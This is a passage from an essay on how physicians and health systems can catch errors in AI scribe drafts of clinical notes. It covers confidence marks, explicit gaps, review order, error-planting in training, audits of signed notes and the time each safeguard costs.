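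Confidence marks would highlight the passages most likely to be wrong. Speech recognition often finds several plausible transcriptions of the same sound, so the software could mark a "did not" where "did" was almost as likely. It could also write the draft several times and mark whatever differs between versions. Bainbridge objected to displays of target values because a computer that can work out the right value could do the monitoring itself. The same objection applies here, so the marks are most useful where the software can detect that something is doubtful but only the physician knows the answer. The danger is that unmarked text looks safe, even when it contains an error that the model repeats in every version. The case for confidence marks in notes is based on this reasoning and still needs testing with physicians.

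Shorter drafts take less time to read, but if a draft is short because it leaves out facts, the physician has to remember them instead. Cutting repetition would be safer. In the notes that the companion paper used for its tests, 32% of the facts appeared more than once. Repetition also hides omissions, because a note can seem complete when a finding is missing from the examination but mentioned in the assessment. The fact-by-fact checker caught none of 57 such omissions, and the single-prompt checker caught four. A draft that stated each fact once, under its proper heading, should be quicker to read and easier to check. However, any fact lost from such a draft would be missing from the whole note, and it is still unknown whether physicians would catch more errors.

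### Drafts that fail obviously

Physicians can spot gaps in a draft more easily if the software marks them. Where the recording contains no examination, the software could print "Examination: nothing recorded" instead of composing a plausible one. For a telephone visit, it could lock the examination heading. If nobody mentioned allergies, it could add a question about them for the physician. Short questions like these might fill many of the gaps found in the study of 3,000 primary-care visits.

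Physicians can overlook even a visible gap, as the signed dictations with blanks showed. The software could block signing until the physician fills each gap, but a hurried physician might then enter "no known allergies" to get past the screen, replacing an omission with a false statement, which is worse. A "not asked" button would let the physician answer truthfully just as quickly. These measures don't help with facts that have no heading of their own, such as the reason for a plan.

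### What to check first, and what to remember beforehand

Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, argues that telling clinicians to review the draft is too vague, because they need to know where drafts tend to go wrong. He recommends checking for predictable errors, such as a clinician's question recorded as something the patient reported, a relative's illness recorded as the patient's own, or a symptom the patient denied recorded as present. Kuhn's article is a narrative review, and he does not test the advice.

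Physicians could check each note in a fixed order, starting with medications and allergies, then the examination and the plan. In Fox's audit, about a third of the distinct errors involved allergies, medications, invented examinations or a missing diagnosis. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed comments that UCSF physicians sent from within the scribe's app. Medication errors were the largest group, at 18.5% of safety-related comments. With this order, a physician who has only 30 seconds before the next patient will at least have read the lines most likely to cause harm.

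But physicians can come to follow a fixed order without thinking. The order may also encourage them to skip the history, where attributing a statement to the wrong speaker is a common error. It is a sensible guess based on where errors cluster, not the result of a trial comparing it with ordinary reading.

To find omissions, the physician takes a different step and lists from memory what the note must contain before opening the draft. For the woman with the shoulder pain, that might be the tenderness on pressing the joint, the ibuprofen she stopped in the spring and the referral. The physician then checks the draft for each item. Making the list first avoids anchoring on the software's version of the visit.

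Checking each fact separately also accounted for most of the automated checkers' improvement. Giving the model the list but still asking for one overall score produced only about a third of that improvement. By analogy, ticking off each item should work better for a physician than reading the draft with the list in mind, but physicians may differ from language models, and the proposal is untested in them. The list cannot include anything the physician has forgotten, so it should work best if written straight after the visit. Saying the list aloud while the patient is still in the room would also put it in the recording.

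In a simple trial, researchers could remove one important fact from some draft notes of simulated visits, randomly assign half of the physicians to make a list before reading the draft, and compare how many in each group notice the missing fact.

### Practice by hand and practice with errors

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, "if this suggestion is laughable", giving them a simulator. Hands-on practice is feasible for clinical notes. A physician could write one note a day without the scribe, which would take about a minute longer than reviewing a draft if the typical saving is a minute per note. The physician would find out whether writing had become harder, and the health system would get a regular sample of unaided notes to compare over time. There is still no good evidence that physicians are losing the ability to write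 notes unaided, so this practice is a precaution. It takes little time and makes most sense for trainees.

Practice at catching errors probably matters more. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it, even though making rare events more frequent is a common suggestion for helping people watch for them. Planting errors in real patients' drafts would also be dangerous, because physicians would miss some of them.

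In training, however, physicians could review simulated visits with errors planted in the drafts, without risk to patients, and find out at once what they had missed. The vigilance experiments on practice and feedback give some reason to expect this to help, but it is unknown whether the benefit would last through months of good drafts. Bainbridge also noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies. Physicians who had practiced only on wrong doses might improve little at finding other kinds of errors.

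### Audits of signed notes

Bainbridge preferred checking the effects of people's actions to checking how they carried them out. By that standard, a health system learns more from comparing signed notes with recordings of the visits than from logging how long physicians spent reading the drafts.

Error monitoring cannot rely on physicians to volunteer reports. At UCSF, physicians commented on 0.93% of 50,123 encounters, and 415 of the 470 physicians never commented. If serious errors were as common there as in the UC Davis pilot, about 2,650 drafts would have contained one, but physicians left only 467 comments on any subject. Dai and colleagues point out that physicians may correct an error without reporting it. Asking them directly works better, but they tire of it. The form in the UC Davis pilot took a median of 38 seconds, yet Taylor reports that most physicians rated fewer than the 20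 drafts requested, despite reminders.

An independent auditor with the recording can find errors that the physician missed, but needs a large sample. At the lowest of the earlier estimates, one signed note in 127 contains a serious error. A random sample of 100 notes would have about a 45% chance of containing no serious errors, and the health system might wrongly conclude that there was no problem. The sample would need about 380 notes to have a 95% chance of including at least one with a serious error. At 15 minutes each, that is 95 hours of listening and reading.

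Auditors can use their time better by concentrating on physicians whose edit rate has fallen sharply, as long as they also check some notes at random, because some physicians may change a word in each note if they know that unedited notes attract attention. Automated checkers could also narrow the search, but an audit based only on their flags would miss the errors they miss. Auditors also have to keep the same standard from year to year. When Fox and colleagues changed only the instructions to their reviewing model, the share of errors it upheld rose from 9% to 79%, so a small change in a hospital's guidelines could look like a change in its notes.

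### The time that safeguards use up

Like Ephrath's computer aid, safeguards can add to the work of the people they are meant to help, especially if a health system adopts them all at once. The table shows how much time some safeguards might take on a day with 20 visits. The times are assumptions, but the number of flags comes from the fact-by-fact checker's results on commercial notes.

| Safeguard | Time for each | Total for the day |
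|---|---|---|
| Listing the essentials before reading | 15 seconds a note | 5 minutes |
| Looking up doses, allergies and other key facts | 30 seconds a note | 10 minutes |
| Answering a checker's flags | 30 seconds a flag, for about 6 flags | 3 minutes |
| Writing one note without the scribe | 1 minute | 1 minute |

That makes 19 minutes, compared with the 16 minutes of documentation time the scribe saved per eight hours of scheduled care in the study of 8,581 clinicians. The added time would be lower for physicians who already look up doses, since their review already includes it. But a physician who currently skims would lose the whole saving.

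The objection is strong against using every safeguard on every note, but weaker against safeguards that take little of the physician's time. Software can fill in the patient's name, sex and visit date from the record, and Chung and colleagues suggest using a checker's results to revise a draft before the clinician sees it. Physicians could write the list from memory only for complicated visits, where a draft has more to leave out. Much of the relief physicians feel does not depend on saving time, so some might still prefer a slower review to typing the note.

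Physicians can check notes carefully only if their schedule allows it. Even then, they may spend the free time on messages and test results, which they always have to deal with. Two minutes set aside for checking after each visit, while the physician's memory is fresh, would probably help more than half an hour at the end of the day.
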